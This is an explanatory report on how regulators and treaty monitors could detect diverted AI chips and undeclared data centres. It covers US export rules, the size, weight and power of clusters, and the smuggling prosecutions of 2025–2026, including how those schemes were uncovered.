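# Detecting covert transfers of AI chips and hidden data centres

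## What counts as covertly moving or hiding AI hardware?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running artificial-intelligence models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips are convenient to control because training a leading model takes thousands of them working together for months, and only a handful of companies can make them. The United States restricts who may buy the best ones, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit what anyone may do with them. A dealer may evade such rules by passing chips to a forbidden buyer, or a state may do so by running them in an undisclosed building.

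### From the chip to the data centre

Manufacturers mount AI chips in servers, commonly eight to a server, together with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. Servers slide into racks, which are metal cabinets about two metres tall. Nvidia also sells whole racks as single machines, with 72 chips wired together. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on the same task, and can range from a couple of servers to several buildings. A data centre is the site that houses the machines and supplies their electricity, cooling and network links.

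Analysts compare clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity, rather than by counting chips, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The measure is crude, since Nvidia's later H200 counts as only one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed, even though its extra memory lets it run large models faster.

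*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility of 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts and fits in a 12-metre container. It puts a facility of 1,000 at about 1 megawatt, and one of 10,000 at about 10 megawatts in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres.

### Chips sold under export controls

Governments already do this work in export control. A government lets its companies sell chips abroad on conditions, then wants to know whether the buyer kept to them. Diversion means sending hardware to a user or place other than the one declared or permitted. This is a current problem. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

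US rules matter most here because Nvidia and its rival AMD are American companies. The US government first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). By autumn 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company wanted the chips.

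The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where chip exports need a licence, because it considers diversion more likely there (BIS, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Chips for US-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the US never enforced.

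The bigger change is to the rules on renting. A Chinese company that could not buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in, say, Malaysia. Such remote access supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to an Institute for Progress figure in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that the centre will give companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch conversion repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

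Two details bear on detection, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains both. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres" that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one service over several buildings. The control also follows the chip after its sale. An operator who starts renting to restricted customers a year later needs a licence then, and operators who were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's start, until mid-February 2027, to get one. (Commercial recommender systems, of the kind that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.)

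This stretches the ordinary idea of diversion, because a forbidden user can now use a chip remotely while it stays in its rack. Location checks won't reveal this, but the operator's customer records may. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep evidence of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including who owns them. If the operator cannot or will not supply enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before shipping.

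Whether the earlier rentals broke the law is disputed. BIS maintains that its 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China covered rentals all along. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 text did not expressly include computing delivered as a service, and Morrison Foerster considers the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Any estimate of diversion before November 2026 therefore depends on whose reading of the ban one accepts.

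Some advanced chips may also go to China lawfully. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for it and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold to US customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the US charges a 25% tariff when they pass through the country.

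Actual deliveries are harder to establish than approvals. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped." Beijing has also restricted imports, and Financial Express cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from Hopper, the H200's product family, in the quarter that ended in October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them.

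An H200 in a Chinese data centre does not by itself prove smuggling, because it may have been imported under a licence. Investigators can only confirm this from the paperwork for that particular chip. A licence would not explain the presence of the advanced versions of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, because the US government never approved their sale to China.

### Agreements to limit AI development

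The other setting, still hypothetical, is an agreement among several states to limit how far or how fast they develop AI. Each state would want to know whether the others were cheating, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to hold back at all without some way to check. The suspect would be a government with its own police, customs service and airspace, rather than a dealer with a false invoice.

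A declared facility is a data centre that its owner or host state has reported to the body that monitors compliance. Hidden capacity consists of AI chips in working clusters that nobody has declared.

How much hardware a cheat would have to hide depends on the limits the agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four of them set numerical limits. Some of these limits apply to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) in a training run, and others apply to the speed of the hardware, in operations per second. The conversions to H100s below are rough and assume that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second at its peak and that a training run achieves 40% of that.

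| What the proposals would do | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ban training runs above | 10^24 FLOP (1,000 H100s for a month) | 10^27 FLOP (100,000 H100s for nearly ten months) |
| License or monitor training runs above | 10^22 FLOP (16 H100s for 18 days) | 10^25 FLOP (1,000 H100s for nearly ten months) |
| Ban hardware faster than | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |
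| License or monitor hardware above | 16 H100s | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

The threshold for a violation ranges from two undeclared servers, under the strictest monitoring rule (from a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues), to equipment drawing around 100 megawatts, under the loosest ban on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect pressure to lower thresholds over time so that they keep covering the same capabilities, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach them.

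### Tracking, finding and watching

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such an agreement into three tasks. Tracking new chips succeeds if all new chips above the threshold end up in monitored facilities. Finding hidden chips succeeds if monitors detect all existing hidden chips above the threshold and bring them into monitored facilities. Watching declared chips succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement.

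The tasks depend on each other. If tracking worked perfectly from the day an agreement began, monitors would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, because no more could disappear afterwards. If that search fails, even perfect tracking covers only the hardware that owners chose to reveal. Baker and colleagues distinguish three forms of undeclared computing, in which a cheat runs secret work in a known data centre, in a secret one, or across a large decentralised collection of chips. Their analysis concerns the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, well above the lowest thresholds in the table.

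A treaty would need all three tasks. Export control is mostly tracking, extended past the factory to the buyer's premises. Since November 2026 it has also included a little watching, because a data centre can now break the rules by its choice of customers. Finding matters less to export officials than to treaty monitors. If a buyer declared 500 chips at an address in Singapore and the chips are not there, officials have grounds to act against the buyer even if they never learn where the chips went. Treaty monitors can't rely on this for chips that changed hands years before the treaty, because those chips may never have had a declared address.

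### Misses and false alarms

A detection method can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm by flagging a violation that doesn't exist. Making a method more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, which can far outnumber correct flags when violations are rare. Suppose five of 10,000 buildings hide a cluster, and a screening method misses one hidden cluster in five and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings. It would find four of the clusters but also flag about 100 innocent buildings, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong. Those flags would help in deciding where to look next, but they wouldn't justify an accusation.

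False alarms also have different consequences in the two settings. An exporter loses time or a sale, while a false accusation of cheating between rival states could bring down the agreement that the monitoring was meant to protect.

### When detection deters

Monitors do not have to catch every violation. They have to make cheating a bad bet, which happens when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

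In another example with invented numbers, a state values a secret cluster at $10 billion and expects exposure to cost it $40 billion in sanctions and lost chip supplies. To deter the state, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25%. A single method with a 10% chance of success creates an expected cost of only $4 billion, so the state still gains by cheating. Three independent methods with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of detecting the cluster. This raises the expected cost to $10.8 billion, slightly more than the cluster is worth. If the cluster has to run for two years and faces the same three checks each year, the chance of detection rises to 47%. These combined probabilities depend on the methods being independent, and three teams of analysts studying the same satellite photograph count as roughly one method.

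The consequences of being caught are the weak term in this inequality. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what the other parties would do after a detection, yet without a credible response the left-hand side is close to zero however good the sensors are. Export controls already carry penalties. Mint mentions fines, criminal charges and the US trade blacklist for operators who ignore the February deadline, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Those penalties deter only if they fall on whoever gains, and a small broker may be punished while the final user keeps the computing power. Frequent false alarms also weaken the consequences, because a guilty party can then dismiss a true detection as another error. A government that believes its survival depends on a lead in AI may value the gain so highly that no plausible sanction outweighs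 it.

Still, the need to stay hidden puts a cheat at a disadvantage. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007), a cryptography paper, studies opponents who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Such a cheat has to get past every check for as long as the cluster runs, so a defender who inspects a random sample needs to succeed only once, whereas a defender facing an attacker who does not mind being noticed has to stop every attempt. The cheat cannot simply refuse inspection either, because, as Baker and colleagues observe, an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. The defender's advantage lasts only while secrecy is worth something to the cheat. A state that has already trained the model it wanted has less reason to stay hidden, so detection after the training run has finished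 may come too late.

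## Which parts of an AI computing system can be moved unnoticed?

Monitors would like to detect a secret cluster while its hardware is still in transit, because a warning after that can come too late. Their chances depend on what they are looking for. Several AI chips fit in a suitcase, but the largest machines in a chip factory travel by cargo aircraft, and a data centre stays where it was built.

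Much of the case for governing AI through its hardware assumes that hardware is hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares computing power with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. For example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

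They argue that hardware is easier to govern partly because it is detectable. A leading AI supercomputer has tens of thousands of chips and draws up to dozens of megawatts, in a building that may cover several football fields. Its owner needs permits and an allocation of power. Hardware is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable too, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. A concentrated supply chain reinforces these advantages.

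The detectability claim is about the finished supercomputer, and little of it applies to a single chip in a box. The other two properties do apply to a single chip, but only for someone who already knows where it is.

### Size, weight and price

The smallest item worth controlling is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory about a centimetre across that sit beside the processor in the same package. NVIDIA's H100 comes either as a card for ordinary servers or as a module for purpose-built ones. The card weighs 1.2 kg and is 27 cm long (NVIDIA, 2022). NVIDIA's own server, the DGX H100, holds eight modules and weighs 130 kg. NVIDIA lists the later DGX B200 at 142 kg.

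Full racks are large and heavy. Supermicro lists the liquid-cooled, 72-chip GB200 NVL72 as 2.2 metres tall and 60 cm wide. Weights are less certain. A vendor's blog post, *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* (Jackes, 2026), gives 1.36 tonnes for the GB300 version. Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt* reports, citing Nvidia, that the next generation weighs nearly two tons.

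Manufacturers rarely publish prices, so the table below assumes $30,000 for a card, $300,000 for an eight-GPU server and $3 million for a rack. Buyers who cannot order legally may pay much more. The entries for memory, chip-making machines and electrical equipment are typical values rather than figures from datasheets.

| Item | Weight | Price per kg | Power | Makers | What it needs before it works |
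|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stack | Under 1 g | Over $200,000 | Part of the chip's | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Factory packaging with a processor |
| H100 card | 1.2 kg | $25,000 | 350 W | Nvidia, using TSMC's factories | A server with enough airflow and power |
| Eight-GPU server | 130 kg | $2,300 | 10.2 kW | Several | A rack, cooling and a network |
| NVL72 rack | About 1.4 t | $2,200 | 120–135 kW | Several | Liquid cooling and a heavy power feed |
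| EUV machine | About 180 t | $1,100 | About 1 MW | ASML only | Months of assembly in a clean room |
| Large transformer | About 100 t | $30 | Passes on about 100 MW | Many | Foundations and a grid connection |
| Diesel generator | About 20 t | $50 | Supplies 2–3 MW | Many | Fuel, exhaust and switchgear |
| Chiller | About 10 t | $30 | 0.3 MW to remove 1 MW of heat | Many | Pipework and outdoor space |
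| Data centre for 10,000 H100s | Does not move | – | About 14 MW before cooling | Many building firms | Land, permits and power |

A server's price per kilogram is a tenth of a card's, because each chip in a server comes with about 16 kg of metal and electronics. Cards are therefore the easiest form of computing power to move unnoticed, though a card has only about three quarters of the module's peak speed (NVIDIA, 2023).

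### Large equipment

An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. It costs about $200 million and travels in dozens of containers, and the maker's engineers assemble it on site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML is the only producer. They also think a covert factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because the plant would be too large and complex.

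EUV machines are hard to hide partly because they are heavy, but also because they have one possible seller and only a handful of plausible buyers, which leaves very few innocent explanations if one turns up anywhere else. Their individual parts are smaller and easier to miss. A 100-tonne transformer needs a special road convoy, which people will notice but not find suspicious, because steelworks and towns need transformers too. The same goes for generators and chillers. Chips are easier to move unnoticed, because an expert can recognise one only after someone opens the box.

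### Shipping 100, 10,000 and 100,000 chips

Each DGX H100 server ships on its own pallet in a box 97 cm long, 71 cm wide and 118 cm high, according to *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, NVIDIA's guide for customers who install these servers. The server, packaging and pallet together weigh 191 kg. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, which weigh 163 tonnes, or 239 tonnes with packaging and pallets.

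The next table assumes that a lorry takes 40 pallets in a single layer and that a large cargo aircraft carries 100 tonnes. It leaves out switches, storage and cables.

| | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers | 13 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| Weight on pallets | 2.5 t | 239 t | 2,388 t |
| Lorries | 1 | 32 | 313 |
| Cargo flights | Part of one | 3 | 24 |
| Assumed price | $3.9 million | $375 million | $3.75 billion |
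| Power of the servers | 0.13 MW | 12.75 MW | 127.5 MW |
| Weight of the same number of cards | 120 kg | 12 t | 120 t |

Thirteen pallets are an ordinary consignment of electronics except for their value. Three aircraft full of identical servers would stand out unless the customer is a large cloud company, but the servers don't have to be sent all at once. Spread over a year, 1,250 pallets come to 24 a week, which is less than one lorry load. Even 100,000 chips need only about six lorries a week. A patient buyer can keep the freight looking normal up to 10,000 chips and probably some way beyond, while a buyer in a hurry may stand out at about a thousand.

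The payments are harder to hide. Those 24 pallets cost about $7 million every week, and some company has to look like a plausible buyer. I expect the invoices to look odd well before the lorries do, at least to an official who sees all the invoices together.

Electricity use cannot be spread out over time the way deliveries can. A training run needs its chips working simultaneously, so 10,000 H100s draw their full 12.75 MW continuously for weeks, roughly the average use of 10,000 American homes. A 100-chip cluster is easy to hide because its load resembles that of a mid-size commercial customer, of which Koopmanschap and Barten count millions. The power supply probably becomes harder to hide than the deliveries somewhere between 1,000 chips (1.3 MW) and 10,000.

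Even a data centre that is hard to hide can be hard to identify. A utility can easily see a steady 10 MW load that it supplies, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and smelters have similar loads. Fewer facilities draw as much power as a data centre with 100,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 MW worldwide in 2023, though the building boom since then must have raised that number.

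Newer chips change these boundaries. If each chip in a GB300 rack does the work of 2.5 H100s, 56 racks can replace the 1,250 servers. The racks weigh about 76 tonnes unpacked instead of 163, and draw 6.7 MW instead of 12.75. The overall shipment is smaller, but each item is bigger and harder to handle. A monitor who set a warning level in pallets or megawatts in 2023 would now miss clusters of the size it was meant to detect.

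### From chips to megawatts

Published estimates of a cluster's power use differ, mostly because they count different equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, which scales to 100 MW for 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 150 MW for 100,000, and the server datasheet implies about 128 MW.

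| Equipment included | Per H100 | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0.70 kW | 7 MW | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | 1.28 kW | 12.8 MW | 128 MW |
| Servers, network and storage (IT power) | 1.42 kW | 14.2 MW | 142 MW |
| IT power plus cooling, if cooling takes 25% of the site's electricity | 1.89 kW | 18.9 MW | 189 MW |

The first row uses the 700 W maximum for an H100 module. Eight of these account for only 5.6 kW of a server's 10.2 kW, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, fans, network adapters and losses in the power supplies. The third row uses NVIDIA's worked example of 127 servers with 1,016 chips, which draws 1.44 MW at peak. The servers use 90% of that and the switches linking the chips use nearly 6%. These are maximum ratings, but NVIDIA notes that servers run at or near their peak continuously on AI work, so the ratings are a fair guide to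 the power used in a training run.

Most of the published figures are close to one of these rows. Sastry and colleagues give more than 25 MW for 20,000 H100s before networking, storage and cooling, which matches the second row. Teague and colleagues start from 70 MW for the chips and reach 150 MW by adding servers and switches, which is close to the third. Their upper figure of 200 MW allows for denser, newer chips. The 10 MW figure matches none of the rows. It is based on a round 1 kW per chip, about a fifth below the server maximum, which is accurate enough to sort facilities by size but not to check a declaration.

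Cooling is the least certain part of a site's power use. Teague and colleagues report that it has historically taken 25–40% of the electricity in air-cooled data centres on land, but only 3% in Project Natick, Microsoft's experiment with servers on the seabed. A site with 142 MW of IT power could therefore draw anywhere from 146 MW to 237 MW in total, depending on how it is cooled.

A site's power draw is decent evidence that it is large, but doesn't reliably show how many chips it has. A 10 MW reading corresponds to about 14,000 H100s if the analyst counts only the chips' power, 7,000 if the whole cluster is included, and 5,300 with the cooling in the last row. The estimate is even less certain if the analyst does not know which chips are inside. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide puts a GB200 rack at about 120 kW, or 1.7 kW per chip, while Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*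 allows 5 MW for 1,152 chips, or 4.3 kW each.

### What a buyer still needs

A smuggled chip may be traceable even though it is small. It does nothing by itself, and somebody could notice the buyer's purchases of the other equipment needed to use it.

To run, an AI chip first needs a server. The H100 card has no fan, so it depends on the server to blow air through it, and NVIDIA warns that the card will not start if the power connector supplies too little power. The module version needs a purpose-built server with special switch chips. This is one reason to divert whole servers, despite their weight.

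In the 1,016-chip example, the network uses 64 high-speed switches to connect the servers to one another and to storage. Cables in the main network can be no longer than 50 metres, so the racks must be close together. The DGX H100 ships without network cables, and according to NVIDIA, the firmware in its network adapters determines which cables are compatible. A buyer can get all this equipment from ordinary dealers, but an order for dozens of matching switches suggests that it is for an AI computing cluster.

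A cluster also needs technicians. NVIDIA's *Safety* instructions allow only technically qualified people to integrate and service these servers, and the company asks customers to contact its support staff for help even with moving one. A buyer with something to hide won't contact NVIDIA, so it has to find technicians elsewhere, and each of them is a possible witness.

The number of technicians a cluster needs depends on how often it breaks down. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 H100s and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100 would have one every three weeks, a cluster of 10,000 about five a day, and a cluster of 100,000 one every half hour. Repairs often require somebody to unplug and reseat a part or clean an optical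 connection. One competent person could probably look after the 100-chip cluster, but the 100,000-chip cluster would need a permanent crew and a steady supply of spares.

The claim that small chips are untraceable is nearly true for a dozen servers, which arrive with their software installed and need only a few cables, one or two switches and little attention. It is wrong for a thousand, because they require too many supporting purchases to pass for something else. Those purchases help investigators only if someone keeps the records and connects them. A dealer who sells a replacement power supply without asking for a serial number, for example, learns nothing about where the server is.

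### Where the original argument needs qualifying

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. They also pointed out that finding a data centre does not reveal what is running in it, and that data centres would be harder to detect if developers learned to train models across many separate sites.

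*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because distributed training could let many modest sites work together as one cluster. Its example is a site with 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would match a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each would draw only about 7 MW before cooling and receive 625 pallets, or 12 a week over a year, so none would look like the supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues described.

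Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detectability depends on size, with large sites mostly visible to satellites and small ones not. Teague and colleagues partly support the original argument for the largest sites. They examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea and found that power and cooling were manageable, but that networking and constant repairs were severe obstacles that only a well-resourced state could overcome, at great cost and delay. They consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely, partly because technicians can walk into them.

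Excludability gives a government less control than the term suggests when it wants to keep chips from someone abroad. Only whoever has a chip can unplug it, and after a sale that is the customer or the customer's customer. The new American rules on renting are meant to control how foreign operators use this power. Quantifiability has proved the most reliable property, at least for an inspector with access to the racks. An inspector outside the site has a power estimate that could be off by a factor of two even if no one has tried to hide anything.

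## How have restricted chips been smuggled, and what exposed it?

US and Taiwanese prosecutors have described how smugglers got restricted chips into China, and the biggest cases involved whole servers. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that in November 2026 the US Justice and Commerce Departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. The six appear to be the American cases below, which involve 16 people and one company.

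Two of those people, Alan Hsu and Ting-Wei Sun, have pleaded guilty. The other entries are allegations, each dated by the latest reported step in the case.

| Case | What moved, or nearly did | Alleged route to China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers (Liaw, Chang, Sun) | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw denies the charges and goes on trial in March 2027; Chang is a fugitive |
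| Greg Lui | Over $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hsu, his company, Gong, Yuan) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted; over $30 million more seized | Singapore and Malaysia, then Hong Kong | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in autumn 2025; Gong and Yuan charged that December |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 machines and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charged November 2025 |
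| Zheng, Kelly and English | Chips worth millions of dollars, sought from a Californian supplier | Thailand | Charged March 2026 |
| ALX Solutions (Geng and Yang) | H100s and gaming GPUs worth millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Charged 2025 |
| Taiwan (nine defendants) | 74 B300 servers delivered, 56 seized | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; some direct | Indicted August 2026 |

### The Supermicro servers

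Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it said the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

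The alleged scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia that ordered servers as if for its own use. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The defendants and the Southeast Asian company's executives allegedly produced false documents naming the company as the final user so that Supermicro would approve the orders internally.

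The Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, which made up 5% of Supermicro's revenue, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Prosecutors say at least $510 million of those servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

At $300,000 to $500,000 a server, $510 million buys 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips. Nothing in the prosecutors' published account suggests that the shipments stood out, though that many servers moving in about three weeks should have been noticeable as freight and even more so in the invoices. If the charges are right, this is not very surprising, because some of the people best placed to question the orders had arranged them.

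Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers at the places where the Asian company was supposedly storing its purchases. The real servers had already left for China. Some of the replicas stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro's compliance team in August 2025. The conspirators allegedly reused some of them for an inspection by the Commerce Department, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting serial-number stickers on the replicas before that inspection.

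The Justice Department's release does not include the result of either visit or the reason investigators first became suspicious. Both visits came months after the April and May shipments, so even an inspector who spotted the replicas at once would have been too late to stop those shipments.

Reports of a conviction in this case refer to Sun, who pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. That article gives November 2026 for Liaw's trial, but the court had already moved it to March 2027, as *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported in June. Sun's plea doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or that all $2.5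 billion of servers went to China.

### False buyers and false labels

Hsu's scheme was cruder. His Texas company, Hao Global, was founded in 2014 but was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying Nvidia chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. The Wire China reports that the seller was Lenovo, a large computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people with links to China.

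Hsu bought the chips inside the United States, so the sale was not an export. The controls applied only when he shipped the chips, and he then lied about the contents. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to prosecutors, the shipping papers described the goods as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) shows that the $160 million combines completed and attempted exports, although some press accounts imply that agents stopped all of it. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips got through.

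In a related case, prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. They allege that Benlin Yuan helped recruit people to inspect mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

The four people charged in November 2025 allegedly used a front company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, which despite its name never took part in a property deal, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). One defendant's electronics business in Alabama supplied the chips, and the group lied about where they were going. Its two completed exports totalled 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with less than a third of an H100's peak speed. That is about 125 H100-equivalents, enough for a small research cluster. Two smaller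 cases also involved cards or loose chips. Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* describes one, involving the Californian company ALX Solutions, and the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the other, which has three defendants.

Lui's case is closer to Supermicro's in scale. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities accuse Lui, who owns a Californian technology company, of helping to smuggle $300 million worth of servers to China. One deal allegedly covered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each, which is close to what a lawful buyer would pay. At that price, $300 million would cover more than 1,000 servers.

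Taiwan's case involves Nvidia's B300, one of the Blackwell chips that Washington has never approved for China. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung say that 50 servers travelled through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong. Formosa Deportiva's *Taiwan charges nine people for smuggling high-end AI servers to China* reports their claims that some defendants set up a company in Japan to receive servers, and that some built fake websites for supposed customers. With eight chips to a server, the 74 that arrived hold nearly 600 chips, or about 1,500 H100-equivalents. (News reports disagree on the number of defendants. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counted eight, while Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, and most later reports give nine.)

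The Taiwanese indictment also accuses insiders. One is an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, a different man from the Supermicro manager, whom prosecutors call the key figure because he authorised the release of the chips. Nvidia says it investigated and found no sign that he knew of any diversion, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Chang faces charges of forgery and breach of trust rather than an export offence, because Taiwan has not yet aligned its chip controls with the American ones.

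The smugglers in these cases lied about either what they were shipping or who would use it. Hsu lied about the contents, which a customs officer could have discovered by opening the box. The Supermicro and Taiwanese defendants allegedly lied about who would use the hardware, and opening the box would not have revealed this because it held exactly what the seller had shipped. The schemes involving the most hardware relied on this second kind of lie, and detecting it requires tracking the goods past the first delivery.

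The smuggling routes were more alike than the lies used to hide them. Almost all ran through countries where Nvidia's customers could then buy freely and where data centres were being built quickly, so server orders had an ordinary explanation. The declared buyer was often a company with little history of using such hardware. In the Hsu and Janford cases, the money came from China before the chips went there.

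### What gave them away

Most of the discoveries that prosecutors have explained came from physical interception. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta in February 2025. That May, an undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized over $30 million of equipment the next day. Law enforcement also stopped the last two exports in the Janford case. Taiwan's coast guard seized the 56 servers in May 2026, two months before the Nvidia manager's arrest. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees in Taiwan.

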